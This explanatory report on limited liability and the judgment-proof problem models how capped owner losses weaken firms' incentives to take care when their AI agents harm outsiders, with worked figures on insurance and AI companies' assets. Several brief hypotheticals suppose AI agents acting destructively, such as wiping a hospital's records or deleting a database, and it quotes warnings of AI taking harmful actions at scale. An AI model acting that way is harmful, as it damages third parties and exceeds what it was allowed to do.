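# The Judgment-Proof Problem: Limited Liability and Owners' Capped Losses from the Harms Their Agents Cause

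## Who pays when a firm's agents harm outsiders

In accident law, the judgment-proof problem is that a party unable to pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm, because others will bear part of the loss. Limited liability creates this problem even when a firm's owners are rich, because shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts.

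Suppose a firm does most of its work through AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little human direction. Its owners have $500 million at stake, its assets would sell for the same amount, and it has no debts or insurance. Its agents then cause $10 billion of damage to people and businesses that never dealt with the firm. The victims sue and win. The firm hands over everything it has, its shares become worthless, and the payments stop there. The owners lose $500 million. The victims recover 5% of their losses and bear the other $9.5 billion, unless a government covers it with public money.

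If an accident causes $100 million in damage, the firm pays in full and the owners lose $100 million. Their loss grows with the damage up to $500 million and then stops, so they lose the same amount whether the damage is $600 million or $10 billion. This $500 million is *the cap*, the most the owners can lose if a court holds the firm liable. Victims may collect less than the owners lose, since some of a firm's value (its staff, its reputation) can disappear when it fails. The amount victims can collect from the firm is its *reachable assets*. The *uncovered harm* is the damage that exceeds reachable assets plus insurance, which is $9.5 billion in the $10 billion accident.

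### What liability is for

Tort law lets the victim of an accident recover losses from whoever caused it, as when a pedestrian sues a driver or a householder sues a polluter upstream. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles, 2006) gives the standard account of tort law's purposes, which are to deter wrongdoing and to do justice by shifting the loss from the victim to the wrongdoer.

Economists judge liability mainly by how well it deters harm, partly because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. In the survey's simplest model, a lawsuit that leads nobody to take more care is pure waste. That is arguably too harsh on the victims, who need the money. The example firm does badly on both compensation and deterrence,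 because its victims get little and its owners had no reason to worry about most of the damage.

An example from Gilles shows how liability encourages people to prevent harm, and how that incentive fails when they have too few assets to pay for it. A homeowner's icy path carries a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury to a visitor, or an average loss of $200, so it is worth spending $90 to clear the ice. A homeowner who would have to pay the full $20,000 has reason to do so. But if a court could reach only $5,000 of the homeowner's assets, leaving the ice would cost the homeowner $50 on average, which is less than the cost of clearing it, even though the risk to the visitor is the same.

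Two main rules determine when an injurer must pay. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under the *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. The homeowner who skips the $90 job of clearing the path, which would prevent $200 of expected harm, is negligent and owes full damages if someone falls. Clearing the path removes that liability. Either rule gives people who can pay the damages enough reason to clear the path.

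Negligence is much more common than strict liability, which courts keep mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Negligence also requires more of a court, which must determine how much care was right and how much the injurer took, while under strict liability it has to measure only the harm. The negligence standard therefore does not cover care that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. For AI agents, a likely equivalent is how attentively an employee reads the agents' reports before approving the next step.

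*Care* here means any spending or effort that makes a harm less likely or smaller. The example firm takes care when it tests its agents, restricts what they can access, or pays people to check their work. Its *activity level* is how many agents it runs, if any, and on which jobs. The negligence rule affects how much care a firm takes but has little effect on its activity level. A firm that has taken the required care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they don't add to its costs or its prices. It therefore does more of the risky business than it would if it had to pay for them. Strict liability corrects this, as long as the firm can pay.

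Customers who suspect that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so a firm that endangers its own customers earns less even if nobody sues. Shavell therefore finds less need for liability where customers can see the risk. The example firm, however, harmed strangers, who buy nothing from it. Nearly all of its incentive to avoid harming them has to come from liability.

### From the agent to the firm to the owners

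In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. *Vicarious liability* makes the principal liable for harm its agent causes. The most important case is an employer's liability for harm its employees cause at work. Parents are sometimes liable for their children in the same way, and contractors for their subcontractors.

The survey gives two main reasons for vicarious liability. First, the employer often understands the danger better than the employee and can reduce it, for example by requiring a training course before anyone drives a load of hazardous waste, or by buying a double-walled tanker. Second, employees usually couldn't pay for the harm themselves. A driver with a few thousand dollars in the bank is judgment-proof in almost any serious crash, and vicarious liability lets the victims collect from the haulage company.

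The law already routinely addresses the judgment-proof problem in one way, by holding a company liable for harm its agents cause. But the company may be unable to pay too. The obvious next step would be to make its owners pay, and limited liability prevents this.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that limited liability has been the prevailing rule for accident claims in the United States, as elsewhere, for more than a century. They also note that hardly anyone denies it lets corporations take risks without bearing the full cost. Its defenders usually argue that firms could not otherwise raise capital efficiently, but Hansmann and Kraakman reject this argument.

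How much limited liability matters depends on how much wealth the owners have outside the firm. If the example firm belongs to a parent company worth $50 billion, the parent could pay for all the damage but doesn't have to, so the whole $9.5 billion shortfall comes from the legal rule. If it belongs to a founder who has put everything into it, abolishing limited liability would change nothing, because the founder has no other assets to collect and so is judgment-proof either way.

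Large, reputable firms can be judgment-proof too. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman argued that new technology and mass litigation had for the first time created a real prospect of claims exceeding the worth of even very large corporations. They use the example of a corporation with $2 billion in net assets that does $3 billion of damage. Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on how its assets compare with the harm it could do. A firm with $500 million can pay for nearly any traffic accident its vans might cause, but not for a failure that its agents repeat across thousands of other companies' systems.

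### Why a bank can protect itself and a bystander cannot

When a company fails owing more than it has, accident victims, banks and suppliers all lose. Few people think that limited liability wrongs the banks and suppliers, who, unlike the victims, chose to deal with the company and could set their terms.

A bank can study a borrower's accounts before it lends. If it dislikes what it finds, it can charge more interest, forbid the company to pay out cash to shareholders, or refuse to lend unless the owners personally guarantee the loan. A supplier can ask for payment in advance. The owners therefore pay for the risk of default in advance, through more expensive credit. Limited liability towards these *voluntary creditors* only divides the risk between parties who have agreed on a price for it, and Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for such debts.

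An *involuntary creditor* is someone to whom a firm owes money although they never chose to deal with it. If a firm's AI agent mistakenly wipes the records of a hospital that has no contract with the firm, the hospital could not have checked the firm's balance sheet beforehand or charged it for the risk. The firm's owners therefore pay nothing for exposing the hospital to a loss that the firm can't cover, and they alone decide how much of their property the hospital can claim.

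The line between the two groups is not always clear. Injured workers and customers do have a contract with the firm, but courts often treat their injuries as torts. Hansmann and Kraakman propose asking whether the victims, as a class, could assess the risk before the injury and decline to deal with the firm if it seemed too great. By that test, a company that hires the example firm, knowing what its agents can do and how few assets the firm has to pay for any harm, is a voluntary creditor. A consumer who clicks through the terms of service probably isn't, at least for risks that no ordinary customer would suspect.

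When a firm goes bankrupt in the United States, lenders who hold collateral collect first, even though they had a chance to bargain with the firm beforehand. Accident victims, who had no such chance, share what remains with the ordinary creditors.

### The software cannot be the defendant

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own assets, and no court can order it to pay damages, so anyone it harms has to bring a claim against the developer that built it, the business that deployed it, or the user who gave it a task.

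For England and Wales, the fullest account of this position is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published this legal statement on non-deliberate harms in July 2026. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the reasoning, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among others. The statement concludes that existing principles can cope without a special regime for AI. It is expert opinion rather than a ruling, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that there is little case law on the subject so far. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, negligence will often decide who pays where no contract settles the matter. If that is right, the negligence rule's weakness in controlling activity levels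 also applies to firms that run AI agents.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the provision took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

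Vicarious liability fits software awkwardly, because it usually makes an employer answer for a liability the employee already has, and an AI agent has no liability of its own. This may not matter much for the example firm, which has the same $500 million whether the victims sue it for its agents' conduct or for its own carelessness in running them. Rules about who is liable for an AI system don't ensure that the defendant can pay. The victims might recover more from a large developer whose model the agents run on, if they could show that the developer was also at fault.

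### Where the term comes from

In everyday legal use, "judgment-proof" describes a debtor from whom a creditor can recover nothing. Merriam-Webster's *Judgment-proof* lists three ways to be one: having no property, having it outside the court's jurisdiction, or having it protected by statute. Nolo's *What Does Judgment Proof Mean?* notes that the word is slightly misleading, because the creditor can still win a judgment but can't collect on it.

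Economists use the term more broadly. The formal analysis began with Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which developed a more general model that also covers liability insurance. Shavell applied the term to anyone who cannot pay everything they owe, and this report does the same. One of his illustrations resembles the example firm. An electric utility with only $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on its safety, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

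On this broader reading, being judgment-proof is a matter of degree. In Gilles's example, someone with $20,000 is not judgment-proof against a $10,000 claim, but is 80% judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim and 98% against a $1 million claim. The example firm is 95% judgment-proof against the $10 billion accident. Gilles adds that assets count only if a creditor can collect them, a condition missing from the earlier economic models.

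In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) proposed a useful distinction between Summers's "disappearing defendant" and Shavell's "judgment proof" defendant, terms that writers had treated as synonyms for years. Victims often fail to bring a disappearing defendant to court, so on average it pays for only a fraction of the harm, while a judgment-proof defendant pays for all the harm up to a cap.

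A cap on a firm's losses and a low chance of having to pay can produce the same expected payment but different incentives to prevent harm. A very rich firm with a 5% chance of having to pay for a $10 billion accident expects to pay $500 million, the same amount the example firm would pay for certain. If each firm could take a precaution that halves the damage to $5 billion, the rich firm would reduce its expected payment by $250 million. The example firm would still lose $500 million, so it would gain nothing by preventing $5 billion of harm.

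Anyone who has to judge whether a firm's owners stand to lose enough needs to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much will owners spend on preventing a harm when their own losses stop at the cap?
2. How much can the owners of this particular firm lose, and how much of that could victims collect?
3. Has anyone arranged the firm's debts, subsidiaries or contracts so that the true sum is smaller than it looks?
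4. With that much to lose, how closely will the owners have the AI agents supervised?
5. Do real firms behave as the theory predicts?
6. If the owners have too little at stake, should the law reach the people and companies behind the firm, require assets or insurance before it may operate, or charge it for the risk in advance?

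## Calculating how much care owners take when their losses are capped

Owners who want to make money will spend on safety as long as each extra dollar saves them more than a dollar in expected losses. Because their losses are capped, they spend less than they would if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's 1986 model makes it possible to calculate how much less.

In the model, an injurer spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, L, which is more than the injurer's wealth, y. For a firm with limited liability, y is the cap on the owners' losses.

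The best amount of care for society as a whole is the amount that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

The first term is the cost of care. The second is the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, an injurer who could pay for all the harm would face the same total and choose the same level of care. An injurer with only y to lose minimises a smaller total:

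x + p(x)y

These owners pay the full cost of care but count only part of the harm it prevents. The example firm's owners count only 5% of that harm.

In this version of the model, owners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain or loss. That is a fair approximation for shareholders who each hold small stakes in many companies. It fits less well for a founder whose wealth is all in one firm, but Shavell's main results on care also hold for risk-averse injurers.

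### The example firm under strict liability

To calculate how far the owners fall short, we need to know how well care works. Suppose that the example firm's agents have a 10% chance of causing the $10 billion accident if the firm spends nothing on care, and that every $13.9 million it spends halves the remaining risk. With x in millions of dollars, the formula is:

p(x) = 0.10 × e^(−0.05x)

The first $1 million of care lowers the risk of an accident by about half a percentage point. This prevents nearly $50 million of expected harm and saves the owners about $2.4 million, so they spend it. Each further million saves them less. They stop once the firm has spent $18.3 million, because another million would save them only about what it costs. The risk is then 4%.

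At that point, spending another $1 million on care would still prevent almost $20 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to other people. The efficient level of care is $78.2 million, which lowers the risk to 0.2%, one-twentieth of the risk under the cap.

The harm is also twenty times the cap, and with this formula the two ratios always match as long as the owners take some care. If the risk were instead inversely proportional to spending on care, the cap would make the accident about 4.5 times as likely (the square root of 20). Shavell proves only that care is too low and that it falls as the owners' wealth falls. The size of the shortfall depends on how much care reduces the risk in the particular business.

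The table gives the result for owners with different amounts at stake, including under the negligence rule.

| Owners' stake | Care under strict liability | Accident risk | Care under negligence | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million or less | none | 10% | none | 10% |
| $500 million | $18.3 million | 4% | $18.3 million | 4% |
| $1 billion | $32.2 million | 2% | $32.2 million | 2% |
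| $2 billion | $46.1 million | 1% | $46.1 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $64.4 million | 0.4% | $78.2 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | $78.2 million | 0.2% | $78.2 million | 0.2% |

Owners with less than $200 million to lose spend nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save them less than a dollar. In Shavell's 1986 model, too, injurers below some level of wealth take no care. This result would not hold if the first precautions were extremely cheap and effective. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) assumes that they are, so even poor injurers in its model take a little care.

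Here x covers only what the firm spends to protect outsiders, beyond what it would spend anyway to sell its services. A firm whose owners choose x = 0 may still test its agents, since customers won't pay for agents that don't work.

Accidents also vary in size. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) accounts for this by replacing the fixed harm with a range of possible harms. The owners then weigh the average amount they would pay. Suppose an accident at the example firm is equally likely to do $200 million or $10 billion of damage. The average harm is $5.1 billion, but the owners would lose $200 million in one case and $500 million in the other, an average of $350 million. The cap now makes an accident about 15 times as likely as it should be. The firm can pay for the smaller accidents in full, which improves its incentives somewhat.

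### Why the negligence rule can work below the full harm

Suppose courts apply the negligence rule and require the efficient $78.2 million of care. The owners can either spend that amount and owe nothing, or ignore the standard and minimise x + p(x)y as before.

For the example firm, ignoring the standard costs less than half as much as complying. The owners spend $18.3 million on care and face a 4% chance of losing $500 million, which adds $20 million on average, for a total of $38.3 million. They behave exactly as they would under strict liability.

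Carelessness costs owners more as their stake grows. Its total cost reaches $78.2 million at a stake of about $3.68 billion, and owners at or above that stake comply with the negligence standard. Under strict liability, owners with a $3.68 billion stake would spend only $58.2 million on care. This is the second half of Shavell's result, that under negligence injurers begin to take full care while they still have less wealth than the harm they could do.

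Under strict liability, the last few million dollars spent on care slightly lower an owner's chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence they remove the liability altogether. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest describe this as two competing subsidies. The cap excuses careless owners from part of the harm, while the negligence rule excuses careful owners from all of it. If owners have enough at stake, the reward for being careful is larger.

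The $3.68 billion threshold is the harm divided by e, or about 37% of the harm. *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) gets the same fraction from an equivalent formula. The fraction also depends on how spending on care reduces the risk. If the risk were inversely proportional to spending, owners would comply once they had $2.5 billion at stake, a quarter of the harm. The example firm has far less at stake than either threshold.

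Ganuza and Gomez also found that courts could get poor injurers to take more care by setting a lower standard of care. The example firm's owners refuse to spend $78.2 million on care because carelessness costs them only $38.3 million. If the court required them to spend just under $38.3 million, they would comply. Their spending on care would roughly double, and the risk would fall from 4% to about 1.5%.

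Courts would find it hard to set the standard this way, because the judge would need to know how much the owners had at stake when they chose their level of care. A standard that fell with the firm's wealth would also reward owners for keeping little money in the firm. Ganuza and Gomez extend their result to a single standard for a whole population of injurers, which should depend on how wealth is distributed among them. But a lower standard for everyone also allows richer firms to take less care.

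The advantage of negligence over strict liability also depends on how courts treat causation. In Shavell's model, a careless firm pays for every accident it has. In practice, it may avoid paying by showing that an accident would have happened even if it had taken proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that this defence removes the whole advantage of negligence in the basic model.

For example, owners with $5 billion at stake would normally comply, because carelessness would cost them $84.4 million, more than complying. With the causation defence, they can spend $64.4 million on care, which leaves a 0.4% risk of an accident. Half of that risk would remain even with full care, so they expect to pay damages only for the other half. That adds $10 million, for a total of $74.4 million, which is less than the cost of complying. With the defence, owners take full care only if they have the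 full $10 billion at stake, up from $3.68 billion.

How often a firm could use this defence depends on the evidence. A log might plainly show that an agent deleted a database because nobody had restricted its access. It would be much harder to establish whether another month of testing would have caught a fault.

### Projects that cost more than they are worth

The owners also decide whether to run the agents. They will do so if the project is worth more than $38.3 million to them, the total they expect to spend on care and lose in accidents. The cost to society is $18.3 million of care plus $400 million of expected harm, or about $418 million.

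A project worth $60 million is therefore attractive to the owners, who gain about $22 million on average, but it leaves society as a whole about $358 million worse off.

Some of these projects would be worth running if the firm took efficient care. The total cost to society would then be $98.2 million, made up of $78.2 million of care and $20 million of expected harm. A project worth $200 million easily exceeds that cost, but it does more harm than good at the example firm's actual level of care, so the remedy is to make the firm more careful. A project worth $60 million should not go ahead, because even with efficient care it would cost society more than it is worth.

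The negligence rule does not solve this problem. The example firm ignores the standard, so it runs the same projects under either rule. Even a richer firm that complies will run any project worth more than $78.2 million, because the rule has little effect on activity levels. A project must be worth $98.2 million to be worthwhile for society, so the gap is $20 million for the richer firm, compared with $380 million for the example firm.

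### When safety spending comes out of the money at stake

The calculation so far assumes that the owners have $500 million to lose no matter how much the firm spends on care. That assumption fits care that consists of effort, such as paying attention while driving. But a firm mostly buys care with money, and victims can't collect money that the firm has already spent on testing.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that an injurer who pays for care out of the assets at stake may take too little care or too much.

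Miceli and Segerson (2002) point out in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that if an accident would bankrupt the firm, it can't lose money in the accident that it has already spent on care. With an accident risk of 4%, a dollar of care therefore costs the owners 96 cents on average, and the victims bear the other 4 cents because they collect less. The owners minimise x + p(x)(y − x), where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and y is the firm's assets before that spending. Because care is cheaper for the owners, they may buy more of it.

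The example firm's owners would spend only about $64,000 more, on top of $18.3 million. They would spend above the efficient level only if they had between about $10.06 billion and $10.08 billion at stake, and then by at most about $40,000.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. In the 2005 article, Shavell notes that the effect becomes less important as accidents become less likely. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, found that excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even when they hold. The effect would matter more for a firm with a 50% chance of disaster, because it would pay only half the cost of its own care.

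Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that the effect shouldn't arise in a firm financed entirely by shareholders. Owners who know that an accident could wipe out the firm have no reason to leave spare cash in it, so they will take it out as dividends. Every dollar the firm spends on care then reduces dividends by a dollar, and the owners bear its full cost. This argument may be too strong, since many firms do keep spare cash for various reasons. But with numbers like the example firm's, it makes almost no difference whether the objection is right.

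Paying for care with money can also change which liability rule works better. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that injurers who pay for care this way, including corporations, take more care under strict liability than under negligence. As Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain, the result depends on the causation defence. A careless firm that can use the defence is less likely to have to pay damages, so spending down its assets in advance saves it less. For the example firm, this amounts to about $40,000 of care, which matters far less than the loss of the $3.68 billion threshold.

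Whether the firm keeps its profits has a larger effect. In a footnote to the 2005 article, Shavell points out that if the firm still holds its earnings from the risky activity when the accident happens, victims can collect those too. Suppose the example firm earns $100 million from its agents and keeps it. The owners then have $600 million at stake, and they raise their spending on care from $18.3 million to $22 million. If they instead pay out the $100 million as a dividend before any accident, they spend only $18.3 million on care.

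### Why containment suffers most

Shavell's model covers care that makes an accident less likely, but care can also reduce the harm an accident causes. The example firm might keep backups of its clients' data, limit how many systems one agent can reach, or install a switch that stops every agent at once. The cap weakens the incentive to take these measures even more than it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents.

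Suppose the accident risk is 4% and a $10 million containment system would cut the damage from $10 billion to $2 billion. The system would reduce expected harm by $320 million, but the owners won't buy it because $2 billion is still far above the cap.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) compares the two kinds of care with an example. An injurer with assets of 100 faces a 10% chance of causing harm of 120, so the expected harm is 12 and the injurer expects to pay 10. If weaker containment doubles the harm to 240, the expected harm rises to 24, but the injurer still expects to pay 10 and so bears none of the increase. If weaker prevention instead doubles the probability to 20%, the expected harm also rises to 24, but the injurer's expected payment rises to 20, so the injurer bears 10 of the added 12.

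Care that only limits the size of an accident is therefore all or nothing. If the owners expect to be bankrupt after any accident, they spend nothing on it. If they have enough at stake to make it worth staying solvent, they bear the whole harm and choose the efficient amount. In their 2003 paper, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that owners choose the efficient amount only if their stake is at least:

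remaining harm + (cost of containment ÷ probability of an accident)

For the system that cuts the damage to $2 billion, this comes to $2 billion plus $250 million, so owners with less than $2.25 billion at stake won't buy it. The example firm's owners would even turn down a $10 million system that cut the damage to $300 million, although the firm could then pay its victims in full. The system would save the owners $200 million in an accident, but at a 4% risk that saving is worth only $8 million to them.

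Some measures make harm both less likely and less severe. A motorist who slows down is less likely to hit someone and will do less damage in a collision, and restricting an AI agent's access may work the same way. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that owners with little at stake take some of this care but too little, and that above a certain stake their care jumps to the efficient level.

A firm that can buy prevention and containment separately may spend too much on one and nothing on the other. Suppose a firm's owners have $3 billion at stake and can buy the $10 million system that cuts the damage to $2 billion. The efficient plan is to buy it and spend $46.1 million on prevention, which leaves an expected harm of $20 million and brings the total cost to $76.1 million. The firm could afford to pay for a $2 billion accident, so its owners would bear all of that cost.

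They can save about $1.9 million by skipping containment and spending $54.2 million on prevention. They then face a 0.67% chance of losing their $3 billion, an average loss of $20 million, which brings their total to $74.2 million. Society is about $45 million worse off, because an accident now does $10 billion of damage and the owners pay for only $3 billion of it.

A firm may spend heavily on testing even if its owners have too little at stake. Its spending on backups, access limits and emergency shutdown is a better sign of how much they have at stake, because owners who expect an accident to ruin them anyway gain nothing from reducing the harm it does.

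### Why the owners do not buy insurance

The firm could buy liability insurance, and the insurer would then compensate the victims. But most of the annual premium would cover losses that the owners would never have borne.

Shavell's 1986 paper illustrates this with an injurer who has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. If the injurer bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go towards the $70,000 that the injurer could not have paid anyway. For the example firm, the share is 95%. At the firm's current accident risk of 4%, full cover would cost at least $400 million, while the owners expect to lose $20 million without insurance.

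A good insurer might check the precautions and charge less if the firm took more care. The firm would then have reason to spend the efficient $78.2 million on care, and the premium would fall to $20 million. The owners' total cost would be $98.2 million, compared with $38.3 million if they did nothing. Society would benefit greatly from the policy, but the owners would pay about $60 million more with it.

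Buying a little cover doesn't help the owners either. If the firm paid $40 million for $1 billion of cover at the current risk, the insurer's $1 billion would go to the victims after an accident, and the owners would still lose everything left in the firm. Paying the $40 million would only leave them with slightly less to lose.

People often buy insurance even when it costs more than their expected losses, because they want to avoid ruin. Shavell finds that cautious injurers buy cover if their wealth is above a critical level and buy none if it is below. To insure, a founder who had put everything into the example firm would have to give up $98.2 million for certain, nearly a fifth of the firm. Without insurance, the founder would spend $18.3 million on care and accept a 4% chance of losing the rest. Only an extremely cautious founder would choose insurance. If insurers could not observe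 the firm's precautions, the critical level of wealth would be higher, and those who did insure would buy only partial cover.

Under the negligence rule, owners in the model have even less reason to insure, because those who take the required care face no liability, and those who plan to be careless would do better to comply than to buy enough cover to protect themselves. In reality, court decisions are uncertain, and Shavell accepts that this might lead cautious owners to insure.

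Firms do buy liability insurance. Shavell notes that when losses vary in size, it may make sense to buy only partial cover. A policy that pays for a $20 million accident protects the owners' own money. The example firm might well hold such a policy and still have no cover for most of a $10 billion accident, so anyone assessing the firm needs to check the policy's limit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to companies developing the most advanced AI systems. It concludes that a firm has no reason to insure against liabilities it is effectively immune to, so it will buy insurance only if the law requires it.

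## Measuring what the owners can lose

To apply the calculation to a real firm, an assessor needs to know how much harm the firm could do and how much its owners would lose if a court held it liable. To judge whether victims would recover their losses, the assessor also needs to know how much the victims could collect.

### From the balance sheet to the cap

The work takes five steps:

1. Estimate the range of harms the firm could be liable for, from routine accidents to the worst plausible one.
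2. List the firm's cash and anything else it could sell, at the price a hurried sale would bring.
3. Subtract what other creditors would take in a bankruptcy, whether they collect before the victims or alongside them.
4. Add any insurance that covers the harm. The total is what victims can collect.
5. Separately, estimate what the owners would lose, including things victims can't collect, such as future profits, staff and reputation.

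The owners' possible loss is easy to measure for the example firm, because both totals are $500 million. Suppose a competitor with more ordinary finances has shares worth $500 million too, owes its suppliers $70 million, and also causes $10 billion of damage.

| The competitor after the accident | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash | 150 |
| Computers and other equipment, in a hurried sale | 100 |
| Bank loan secured on the equipment | −80 |
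| Left for victims and suppliers | 170 |
| Suppliers' share | −1 |
| Liability insurance | +50 |
| **Victims collect** | **219** |
| **Owners lose** | **500** |

The suppliers get only about $1 million because they share the remaining assets with the victims in proportion to their claims, and the victims' claims are far larger. They would get more after a smaller disaster. If the accident did $300 million of damage and made the firm fail by driving away its customers, the suppliers would get $37 million of the $170 million. Lawyers and administrators would collect their fees before anyone else.

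The owners lose more than twice what the victims collect. The competitor's saleable assets, minus its debts, account for only $100 million of the share value, and the other $400 million is what investors expect the business to earn. For a company with traded shares, the market value is the usual estimate for the fifth step. It already includes the cash and equipment, so adding them again would count them twice.

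The first step is the most uncertain. At the low end, CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms that companies paid to hackers, from $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021 to $19 million by a law firm in 2026, and adds that disruption, legal fees and recovery push the full cost higher. At the high end, companies' warnings to investors are a place to start. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found 93 pages of risk factors in the filing, among them AI systems that take harmful actions "independently and at scale". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from shareholder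 lawsuits, and the quoted warnings give no dollar figure for the harm.

The assessor should also separate the harm a firm causes from the damages it owes. Courts often refuse to compensate people who lost income but suffered no injury or property damage, so the damages may be much smaller than the harm.

The second step can mistakenly include computers that the firm uses but doesn't own. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital in the entire first half. Anthropic rents most of the computers it uses. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported $36 billion deal, not yet confirmed as closed, in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Because that company would own the chips,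 victims of an accident at Anthropic could not have them sold to pay their claims.

### Why a high share price is not a fund for victims

Suppose investors expected such high profits from the example firm that its shares were worth $2 billion, while its assets would still sell for $500 million. Under strict liability, its owners would then have more to lose, so they would spend $46.1 million on care instead of $18.3 million, and the risk of the $10 billion accident would fall from 4% to 1%. If the accident happened anyway, the victims would still recover about 5% of their losses, because the expected profits would not be available to compensate them.

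A firm's shares belong to its shareholders, not to the firm, and their price is what investors will pay for a few of them while the business looks promising. The firm can issue new shares to raise money, and this may well work after a moderate accident. If the $2 billion firm owed $800 million, new investors could supply the missing $300 million and still own part of a valuable business, so the victims would collect in full. Nobody would invest in the same firm if it owed $10 billion. An accident that destroys customers' trust can also wipe out the expected profits, which makes even a modest debt impossible to finance.

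A bankruptcy court can sometimes keep the business running and give it to the creditors, including the victims, who then collect some of the later profits. How much they get depends on whether the staff and customers stay.

Even careful work can confuse the liability that would bankrupt a company with the amount its owners would lose. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, considers an AI company worth $800 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes that a $400 billion liability would bankrupt the company, because much of its value is goodwill, and so caps the owners' loss at $400 billion. Their expected loss is then $40 million, against $500 million for society. But the owners would lose the full $800 billion if the company failed, so their expected loss is $80 million. On Baker's assumption about how well safety spending works, they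 would spend about $19.3 million on safety, rather than the $13.3 million Baker calculates. The efficient amount is $35.2 million.

With these numbers, any damages bill between $400 billion and $800 billion would cost the owners more than the bill itself. If anything, they would have too much reason to guard against harms of that size.

### Could the leading AI companies pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout tested whether a sudden $20 billion liability would leave each of the leading AI developers unable to pay. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers seem willing to cover for one company, not as an estimate of how much harm AI could do.

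Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed the test easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Several start-ups probably failed it. Mistral was worth about $6 billion and Scale AI about $13 billion, and such firms' assets are mostly software, reputation and the knowledge of their staff. The staff can leave quickly, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

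Trout was less sure about the rest. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025 but had lost a reported $5 billion the year before, so its ability to pay for a disaster depended on whether investors would supply more money afterward. Trout thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay, partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But Musk would not have to pay, so an assessor should count his wealth only if he has signed a guarantee.

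Trout listed Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, among the start-ups that a $20 billion loss could bankrupt, but considered it the most likely of them to raise the money. The company's share-sale filing, an S-1, has since made that assessment out of date. By Tully's reading, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $20 billion judgment would take about a sixth of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money on hand at $131 billion. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in mid-2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and by October Tully expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

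Very little of that valuation comes from present earnings. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, and adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion. At $1.8 trillion, the company would be worth more than 500 times its annualized adjusted operating income. The accounts also show an $80 billion loss for the half-year, but most of it came from revaluing convertible notes. That revaluation took no cash out of the company, so it does not reduce what victims could collect.

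Anthropic's commitments matter more. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which the company can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, as does Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic will spend much of its cash on these contracts unless revenue keeps growing, so the $122 billion figure for October 2026 is a poor guide to what it will hold on the day of an accident. If the company failed, its computing suppliers would claim alongside the victims.

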